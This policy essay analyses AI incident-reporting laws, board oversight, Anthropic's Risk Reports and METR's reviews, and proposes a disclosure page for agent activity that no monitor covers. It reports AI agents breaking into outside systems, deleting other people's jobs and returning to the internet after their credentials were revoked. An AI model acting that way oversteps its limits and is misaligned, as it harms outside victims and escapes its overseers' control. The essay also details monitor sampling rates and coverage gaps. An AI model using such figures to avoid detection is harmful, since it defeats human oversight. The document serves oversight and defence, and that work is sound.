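The fourth kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The theft of a model's weights would not count by itself if nobody had been hurt yet.

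OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone. The law did not cover that attack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Neither of Anthropic's two gaps seems to fit the definition either. Anthropic found no clear misuse during the months without filters, and it thinks the agents that deleted other people's jobs did so by accident.

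The act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a company manages it, may do more to expose gaps. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that claims to filter all risky traffic therefore has a legal reason to check that claim first. But the ban also covers voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to recommend publishing less.

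The law can also penalize a company for not following its own framework. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Missing a Roadmap goal would therefore not by itself break the law.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. It is hard to tell how much companies have reported so far. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's web page for its confidential reporting portal, does not list the number of filings.

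OpenAI itself asked California in August to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). A fairly easy improvement would be to expand the definition of an incident to include any unauthorized access to an outsider's systems, which would have covered both OpenAI's attack and Anthropic's break-ins.

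### New York and Europe

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Like SB 53's, its public requirements are mostly about plans and processes.

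The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office its framework, which is a plan, and a report on each model, while the public receives a summary at most. The model report has to explain why the risks that remain after safeguards are acceptable, so it is the closest of these documents to a statement of remaining risk.

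The Code also defines incidents more broadly. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, even if nobody is hurt. The AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, whereas California's office has to rely on what the company sends. The AI Office could therefore ask which agents a developer's monitor doesn't cover, although the Code doesn't explicitly require a coverage figure.

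### What directors have to know

Directors can ask for any figure they like. The law requires much less of them.

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight. The *Caremark* decision of 1996 requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to the board. They also must not ignore the warnings it produces. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers had kept the board informed about operations. The court let a shareholder's suit proceed because, according to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety.

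An AI developer's board that never discussed the safety of its agents would be in a similarly weak position. But courts ask whether directors made an honest effort to stay informed, and they rarely second-guess the choice of what to measure. A board that received a quarterly list of milestones and followed up on the late ones would probably have met its duty, even if a third of agent actions went unchecked.

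US cybersecurity disclosure rules offer a model for informing investors. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Their annual reports also describe how they manage cyber risk and how the board oversees it. These disclosures cover incidents and processes, so investors still don't learn what share of a company's accounts lacks multi-factor login. Companies may leave out technical details that would hamper their response, which suggests that they can disclose incidents promptly without giving attackers instructions.

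### Who approves Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's board receives more information than the law seems to require, but usually after executives have made their decision. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its experts draft each Risk Report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the models. After deciding, they send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

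The exception is that both the board and the Trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers already pose similar risks. Their approval is therefore required where the company would be most tempted to make an excuse. But the directors still only read the report, and don't decide on it, when the company claims that its risk is low in absolute terms, which is the kind of claim Anthropic had to correct for February.

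The Trust can do more than receive reports. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect some of the directors and, over time, a majority. On April 29, 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out, and the power gives outsiders little reassurance until it is used. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should at least request a review next time. The omission isn't strong evidence that the Trust is passive, because the power was less than four months old and METR later reviewed parts of the August report anyway.

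The next report may need a review even if the Trust doesn't ask for one. The policy requires a review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the report's redactions stop readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic reported meeting that threshold in November, though it based this on what it expects from future models. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide alone that the redactions are serious enough to require a review. The reviewers must see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. They have 30 days to comment publicly and may finish after the company has made its decision.

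### What METR found when it checked

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since the pilot in 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts. The two reviews it completed in spring 2026 illustrate what such access can achieve.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report and answered questions on more than two dozen points. METR agreed with the conclusion but had two major objections. The model might have behaved well in tests because it recognized them as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

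Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for training environments that rewarded seeking power had failed to run on 4% of environments. Staff had looked at those environments by hand, which substantially reduced METR's concern. METR also recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. A reader who knew only that Anthropic monitored Claude Code might have assumed a much higher share than 10%.

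Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends its review of the original, which is more useful to anyone who wants to know what the company would have published without outside review.

The second review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was harsher. It covered the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that its models could automate research. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use.

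The survey of 16 employees was again the main problem. It asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic contacted the five employees who initially gave higher answers, and reported afterward that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

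That correction is small, but an outsider would have found it very hard to make from the public report. The review was also late. METR finished it on April 27, after Anthropic had developed the more capable Mythos Preview, and the conclusions did not apply to that model.

METR reviewed only one section of the report, and not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where the rating later turned out to be wrong. It might have missed the mistake even if it had reviewed them, because Anthropic did not know that the feedback platforms lacked filters, and even an unredacted draft would not have mentioned it. Reviewers who work from a company's document can find weak reasoning much more easily than they can find a platform the document leaves out.

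Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review. That makes a favorable review less convincing, because readers can't be sure they would have seen an unfavorable one. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so readers could have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a review.

### Evaluators inside the company

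An evaluator who works inside a company, as METR staff have done at Anthropic and OpenAI, can look for things the company's report leaves out. This is probably the best way to check an inventory of agents, because the evaluator doesn't have to start from the company's list.

Outside evaluation is also expensive and intrusive. The evaluator sees some of the company's most valuable secrets, and few people have both the skills and the independence to do it. So far evaluators have come in at the company's invitation, so the company can choose a convenient month or a well-monitored system.

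California does not yet require any of this. Its new audit laws create a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and, from 2029, a register of people who audit AI, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Neither requires developers to have an audit. On September 18 the governor ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 whether to make independent verification mandatory and place auditors inside companies. California's decision could affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. The White House's December 31 deadline for hiring external auditors may produce results sooner, but the auditors will need access to more than finished reports.

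### A congressman's questions

Rep. Casar tried to check Anthropic's account with much less access. He wrote to the company on August 10 about the break-ins during its hacking tests and received a reply two weeks later. In a second letter on September 2, he complained that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions.

Several of those questions asked for information a reader would need to judge the remaining risk. He wanted to know which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He also asked whether Anthropic had told any government body when its internal models acted outside their authorized containers, and whether there had been any break-ins besides the three known ones. Anthropic's staff found a fourth.

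Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behavior. He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim without the logs. He is right, but the logs might also contain details of how the models broke into real organizations, so publishing them in full could harm the victims. A technically skilled reviewer would also learn more from them than a congressional office would.

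Casar set a September 15 deadline for full answers, but a single member of Congress can't compel a company to reply. A committee with subpoena power could, and it could examine sensitive material in closed session. Anthropic's later reports, including its search of 481 million transcripts, addressed some of his questions, but the company still decided what to release and when.

### What to withhold

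The best argument for not disclosing a gap is that it may still be open. If Anthropic had announced in March that its filters did not run on the feedback platforms, people seeking help with a weapon would have known to look for work on those platforms. A future model trained on public reports could also learn which internal tools lacked a monitor, and even an overall sampling rate might help it estimate its chance of being caught.

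Anthropic's policy also allows redactions to protect intellectual property and privacy and to comply with the law. Anthropic removed five passages from the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and thought that publishing them would have hurt Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released some of the information in one passage with little harm. This is good evidence that Anthropic was not hiding bad news in that report, but weaker evidence that redactions are mainly meant to stop attackers.

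Other redactions are harder for outsiders to defend. The contents page of Anthropic's February Risk Report lists an appendix whose title and text are both redacted, so readers can't tell what it covers. According to The Next Web, Claude's review of the August draft suggested that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account of the incident it removed. The published report doesn't include one.

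Readers have to guess whether such omissions matter. Mowshowitz viewed the August report favorably on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it." An outside reviewer can replace part of that assumption with evidence. For example, METR stated in its report on four developers that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR could write this because it had seen the redacted material.

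Companies could resolve much of the dispute by reporting the size of a gap separately from its location. An attacker mainly needs to know where the gap is and how to use it, while a board or a voter needs to know how much exposure it leaves and for how long. If Anthropic had known in March that filters were missing from a surface with 400,000 exchanges a day, it could have reported that then and named the surface after fixing it. This would be harder for a small company with only two or three surfaces, because the size alone might reveal the location.

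SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe, as far as is safe, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the original text for five years. Keeping the original could discourage a company from hiding something embarrassing, because investigators could find out after a disaster what the company had known.

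### Telling a regulator in confidence

A company can also report the full details to a regulator and a shorter version to the public. California already uses this arrangement for internal risk, and the EU uses it for model reports. The regulator can learn where a gap remains without the details being revealed to attackers, and can compare companies that would not publish comparable figures.

Banking is the most developed precedent. US bank examiners read a bank's internal records and rate it from 1 to 5. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on the premises or nearby all year. Banks may not publish their ratings. This confidentiality gives a bank less reason to hide its problems, and it keeps customers from rushing to withdraw their money over a weakness the bank could fix in a month.

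When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found serious problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. Depositors and most investors could not see the warnings, so they could not pressure the bank themselves.

Confidential reporting on AI could fail in the same way, and California's version is weaker than bank supervision. Companies write their own summaries for the state's emergency office, and SB 53 gives the office neither examiners to test them nor the power to order a fix. Without helping attackers, the office could at least publish which companies had filed a summary of internal risk each quarter and whether each summary included a figure for unmonitored agent activity.

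## What a disclosure of uncovered agent risk would contain

Anthropic's August Risk Report is 186 pages long. The Next Web noted that most press coverage led with the new misalignment rating. The account of the missing biological weapons filters is in the fourth section, where a director with an hour to prepare for a meeting could easily have missed it. A one-page summary of agent activity that no working control covers would make such gaps much harder to overlook.

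Two recent proposals supply much of what the disclosure needs. Charnock and colleagues drew up a table of questions for developers about their internal models, including how long the models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They also ask what safeguards a developer has and how it stress-tested them, but not what share of agent activity a monitor reads. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence by whether a misbehaving model or a malicious employee would have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Control coverage is mostly evidence about opportunity.

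### The page for one month

Suppose the invented developer's agents took their million actions in March, and staff found the unlisted tool at the end of that month. One team had built the tool so that agents could help with customer support.

| Surface | What agents can do there | Actions | Harm weight | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | Edit code, which a person approves before release | 900,000 | 1 | 100% |
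| Research cluster | Start training runs and change the tests for the next model | 90,000 | 10 | 5% |
| Support tool | Change settings on customers' live systems | 10,000 | 20 | 0% |

The rest of the page measures exposure in units, where one unit is one action with a harm weight of 1.

| Line | Entry for March |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Three surfaces, which account for 98% of the output on the company's computing bills. Two access keys still have no owner. |
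| Exposure examined | 945,000 of 2 million units, or 47% |
| Recognition | The monitor flagged 80 of 100 harmful actions that testers planted on March 10. For tampering with test results, it flagged 6 of 20. |
| Response | Staff stopped 72 of those 80 within the time limit for that kind of harm. The slowest response took nine hours. |
| Exposure covered | 34%, which leaves 1.32 million units uncovered |
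| Known gaps | 95% of research cluster actions go unread (head of research computing, June 30). The support tool has no monitor (head of support engineering, April 30). |
| Surfaces found | The support tool, in use since January. Staff traced it from an access key with no owner. February's covered exposure falls from 37.8% to 34.0% after correction. |
| Exemptions and outages | Sampling on the research cluster stopped for 48 hours (6,000 actions). Two employees were exempt from logging all month (about 1,200 actions, judging by computing use). |
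| Incidents | Two, or one per million units of exposure. The monitor caught one and a customer reported the other. |
| Remaining risk | The chance that an agent seriously damages an outside system by the end of June is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10. The chief executive accepted this on April 8. |

### What each line would reveal

The inventory line would show activity that nobody has listed. The company can't say where 2% of its computing output comes from, and a director can ask about that without understanding the tools involved. As a precedent, a 2022 cybersecurity directive requires US federal civilian agencies to run an automated search for devices on their networks every seven days, but agents appear and disappear much faster than devices. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, and logs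 of what agents do. If each identifier also recorded who or what had started the agent, staff could trace a chain of sub-agents back to one employee's session.

Listing the permissions on each surface shows where agents take few actions but could do a lot of damage. The support tool accounts for 1% of the actions but 10% of the exposure. Charnock and colleagues usefully define internal deployment by the task, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Many earlier definitions cover only systems that outsiders can't use, so a company could leave out an agent that edits its training code just because the agent runs on a model that customers can also buy.

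Anthropic's figures are the closest real equivalent to the share examined. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor reads all the extended-thinking outputs from common agent tools, but not the prompts that led to them. A second monitor reads both prompts and outputs for 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use and, inconsistently, 0.02% of everything else. Roughly half of the text from agent tools passes through the second monitor at some point. The entry should include what the monitor reads as well as how often, because an action can look harmless to a monitor that hasn't seen the instruction behind it. It should also include the volume and permissions for each category, so that readers can tell how much exposure a rate of 0.2% leaves.

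The recognition line has a date because a test from before the last model upgrade may no longer apply. The breakdown by kind of harm shows that an agent in this company that tampers with test results will usually go undetected. The response line would reveal a different problem, such as a good monitor whose alerts nobody reads at weekends. Security teams already track how long intruders stay undetected and how long staff take to remove them, and a developer could use the same measures for agents.

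Some gaps stay open because nobody is responsible for closing them, even though everyone knows about them. Engineers in older industries keep hazard logs for this reason. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that an organization can use such a log to assign an action for each unacceptable hazard. A disclosure would likewise list an owner and a closing date for each gap, so that readers notice if the same gap appears for a third quarter.

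The entry on surfaces found since the last report shows how far to trust the previous inventory. Anthropic admitted such a gap in August, when it wrote of its monitoring of internal agents, "What this work missed was evaluations." A company that finds no new surfaces for a year may have a complete inventory or may have stopped looking, so the entry has to describe how the company searched.

For each exemption or outage, the disclosure would report how many hours it lasted and how many exchanges it affected. A bug weakened one of Anthropic's defenses against rivals who train their own models on Claude's outputs. It affected one surface for a few days after the launch of Fable 5. Traffic is often unusually heavy just after a launch, so the number of affected exchanges would be more informative than the number of days. The disclosure would also have included Anthropic's eleven months without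 biological filters, if anyone had known about them.

How someone noticed an incident can matter more than how many incidents there were. In March, the customer reported an incident that the monitor had missed. Anthropic's entry for the earliest of its break-ins would have read "after about three months, following another company's disclosure", and a director would probably have asked why. The office of Rep. Casar complained about that delay.

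The last line names the risk owner, the safety engineers' term for the person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues mention a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to reduce scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend) from over 10% to under 1% in their tests. Someone still has to accept the remaining scheming. The entry should also refer to the argument behind it. METR, for example, agreed with one of Anthropic's ratings of "very low" but found that the evidence in the report didn't support it.

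### The milestone report for the same month

The same company could truthfully publish the list on the left.

| Milestone report for March | What the disclosure adds |
|---|---|
| Monitor for coding tools launched two weeks early | It reads everything there, which is 45% of the company's exposure |
| Monitor for the research cluster launched on schedule | It reads one action in 20 and was off for two days |
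| All engineers completed training in responding to alerts | Staff stopped 72 of 100 planted harmful actions in time |
| First inventory of agent tools completed | It left out a tool with 10% of the exposure |

Every item on the left is good news, and the company should be pleased with the first one. But the launch on the research cluster counts as a full launch, even though the monitor reads very little there. Nobody had planned any work on the support tool, so it can't be behind schedule.

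### A month when progress and coverage diverge

In April the company fixes what it found. It connects the support tool to the monitor 12 days early, so the monitor reads all of that tool's actions (ignoring the days before the connection). It also doubles sampling on the research cluster to 10%, as planned. The milestone report is again entirely positive.

Meanwhile, agents take three times as many actions on every surface. Alerts roughly triple too, and the same staff now act in time on 60% of the harmful actions that the monitor recognizes, down from 90%.

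| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 1 million | 3 million |
| Total exposure, in units | 2 million | 6 million |
| Exposure examined | 47% | 60% |
| Recognized, if examined | 80% | 80% |
| Acted on in time, if recognized | 90% | 60% |
| Exposure covered | 34% | 29% |
| Uncovered exposure, in units | 1.32 million | 4.29 million |

Uncovered exposure more than tripled in a month when the company met every goal. Slower responses explain only part of this. If staff had kept up with the alerts, the company would have covered 43% of its exposure, clearly more than in March, but the uncovered amount would still have grown to 3.43 million units.

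Even if the company had examined every action in April and kept March's recognition and response rates, it would have covered 72% of the exposure and left 1.68 million units uncovered, still more than in March. It might do better to restrict what agents can do. If a person had to approve any change that agents made to training runs or tests, and this lowered the research cluster's harm weight from 10 to 2, April's uncovered exposure would drop from 4.29 million to about 2.2 million units with no change to the monitor.

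Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. In early April, around the time the company announced that it had completed two Roadmap goals, its security team determined that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", partly because its staff used autonomous agents so much. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features until they met strict criteria. The Roadmap's log first reflected the shift on May 5.

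Anthropic's staff were also producing training environments faster than the review system could vet them that spring, so in April the company froze changes for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Before the freeze, the number of reviewed environments could have risen every week while the backlog of unreviewed ones grew.

### Thresholds set in advance

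A director who saw April's figures would still need to know whether they were bad enough to act on. Makers of self-driving vehicles address this with safety performance indicators, which the safety standard UL 4600 requires. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and ties the result to a claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that if the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to respond. It might slow the vehicles down, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.

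In its safety case, the invented developer might claim that staff act in time on at least 80% of recognized harmful actions and that uncovered exposure stays below 1.5 million units. Both claims held in March and failed in April. The company could have decided beforehand to stop new agent work on the research cluster if either claim failed.

Stelling and colleagues describe a related method that pairs a measure of risk with a measure of control. If total exposure reaches 6 million units, for example, the company must cover at least 75% of it to leave no more than 1.5 million units uncovered. If it can't, it should pause. With this method, the company would have known before April that it couldn't safely triple its use of agents, since even full monitoring would have covered only 72% of the exposure.

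These thresholds would also avoid a weakness in reporting by model. Delaney and colleagues want a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. That is sensible, but the invented company could have used the same models in both months, in which case this rule would not have required a new report. Feakins and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. They say AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy, while safety cases in other industries cover a system from design to retirement.

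An indicator can look fine while the claim behind it is false, so Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that test the other indicators. Three of them would be useful here:

- A serious loss occurs although no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. The company was measuring the wrong things.
- New violations of an indicator arrive before staff have finished analyzing the earlier ones. The staff are overloaded, as they were in April.
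- The same violation recurs after the company has responded to it. The response didn't work.

Under a rule of the third kind, OpenAI's leaders might have learned in July that revoking the agents' credentials had not solved the problem, since agents were back on the internet three days after the second alert.

Someone still has to set the thresholds. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case. AI developers have been reluctant to define the term, and all 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. A company that set its own limit at 5 million units would have passed in April. The board should therefore approve the thresholds, and a regulator should see any changes to them.

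### Ways to improve the figures without improving safety

A company can raise its covered exposure by moving activity between categories. If it relabels half of the research cluster's actions as coding work, with a harm weight of 1, and changes nothing else, March's covered exposure rises from 34% to 42%. The company can prevent this by basing weights on what an agent is able to do, whatever its team calls the work. It should also recalculate the previous month whenever it changes a category. An auditor could then independently classify a random sample of actions and compare the results.

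The company could report that it covers 72% of exposure by narrowing the total to its coding tools. Delaney and colleagues would generally let developers focus their reports on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. This saves effort, but it could exclude an older model that runs a tool like the support tool. The best defense is to compare the total with the computing bills and count any unexplained use as uncovered, at the highest weight. In March the unexplained 2% would be about 20,000 actions with a weight of 20, and covered exposure would fall to about 28%, which gives managers a reason to find the source. This comparison doesn't catch agents that run on another supplier's models, because those run on someone else's servers.

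Engineers who know the planted cases will tune the monitor to them, perhaps without meaning to. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about Anthropic's alignment tests, because a company that knows in advance what it will measure tends to work on that measure. A separate team should write new cases each quarter and keep them from the people who build the monitor. Outside evaluators could write some of them. The company can also compare the planted results with real incidents, much as UL 4600 recommends checking the predictions of leading measures against what later happens. If the monitor catches 80% of planted cases but customers and employees keep finding most of the real incidents, the planted cases are too easy. The two incidents in March are too few to tell. None of these steps fully solves the problem, because nobody knows what a model hiding its intentions would do.

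A large developer already has the records for most of the page. The main exception is the planted cases, which at four hours each would take one person ten weeks for a set of 100. Reusing old cases would save time but make tuning easier. A reasonable compromise is to test recognition every quarter and update the other figures monthly. A small company could plant 20 cases and accept a much less certain result.

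The 34% figure for covered exposure looks more exact than it is. A result of 80 out of 100 is compatible with a true recognition rate of about 71% to 87%. If the right harm weight for the research cluster is somewhere between 5 and 20, covered exposure could be between 22% and 47%. The public version should give "about a third" with that range. Comparisons between months are more reliable, because the same uncertain weights apply to both. For any weight from 5 to 20, uncovered exposure grew by a factor of 3.1 to 3.4 between March and April.

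These countermeasures would help little if the company filled in the page only because it had to. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", where a document merely confirms a decision already made. An occasional entry that embarrasses the company, such as a surface it should have found months ago, is a sign that people are using the page.

### Who should see which line

The board should receive every line of the disclosure, including the names of surfaces and owners, because it has to decide what to fix and what to accept. The public can have a shorter version.

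| Line | Suitable for the public | For the board and a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and permissions | Number of surfaces, and the share of computing output they account for | Names of surfaces and what agents can do on each |
| Share examined and exposure covered | Company-wide ranges, and the trend in uncovered exposure | Rates for each surface |
| Recognition and response | Overall rates and the date of the test | Rates for each kind of harm |
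| Known gaps | How many, how much exposure they leave and how old the oldest is | Location, owner and closing date |
| Surfaces found, exemptions and outages | Full details once the company has closed the gap | Full details immediately |
| Incidents | Number, rate and how someone noticed each one | Details that could harm the victims |
| Remaining risk | The range and who accepted it | The calculation, and any internal objections |

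Some material should go only to a regulator or its evaluators. They need samples of raw activity to check how the company classified it, and some of the planted cases to judge whether they were realistic. Publishing the cases would spoil them, because future models might train on them. Delaney and colleagues also recommend a confidential annex for regulators on threats from employees, including details of security vetting and how many people have each level of access. If published, that information could help a malicious employee.

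Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give some sensitive facts to regulators first and publish them after a short delay. The company could do the same with this page. In March it would tell the public that an unmonitored surface accounted for 10% of its exposure, and in May, once the monitor was connected, it could identify the surface as the support tool.
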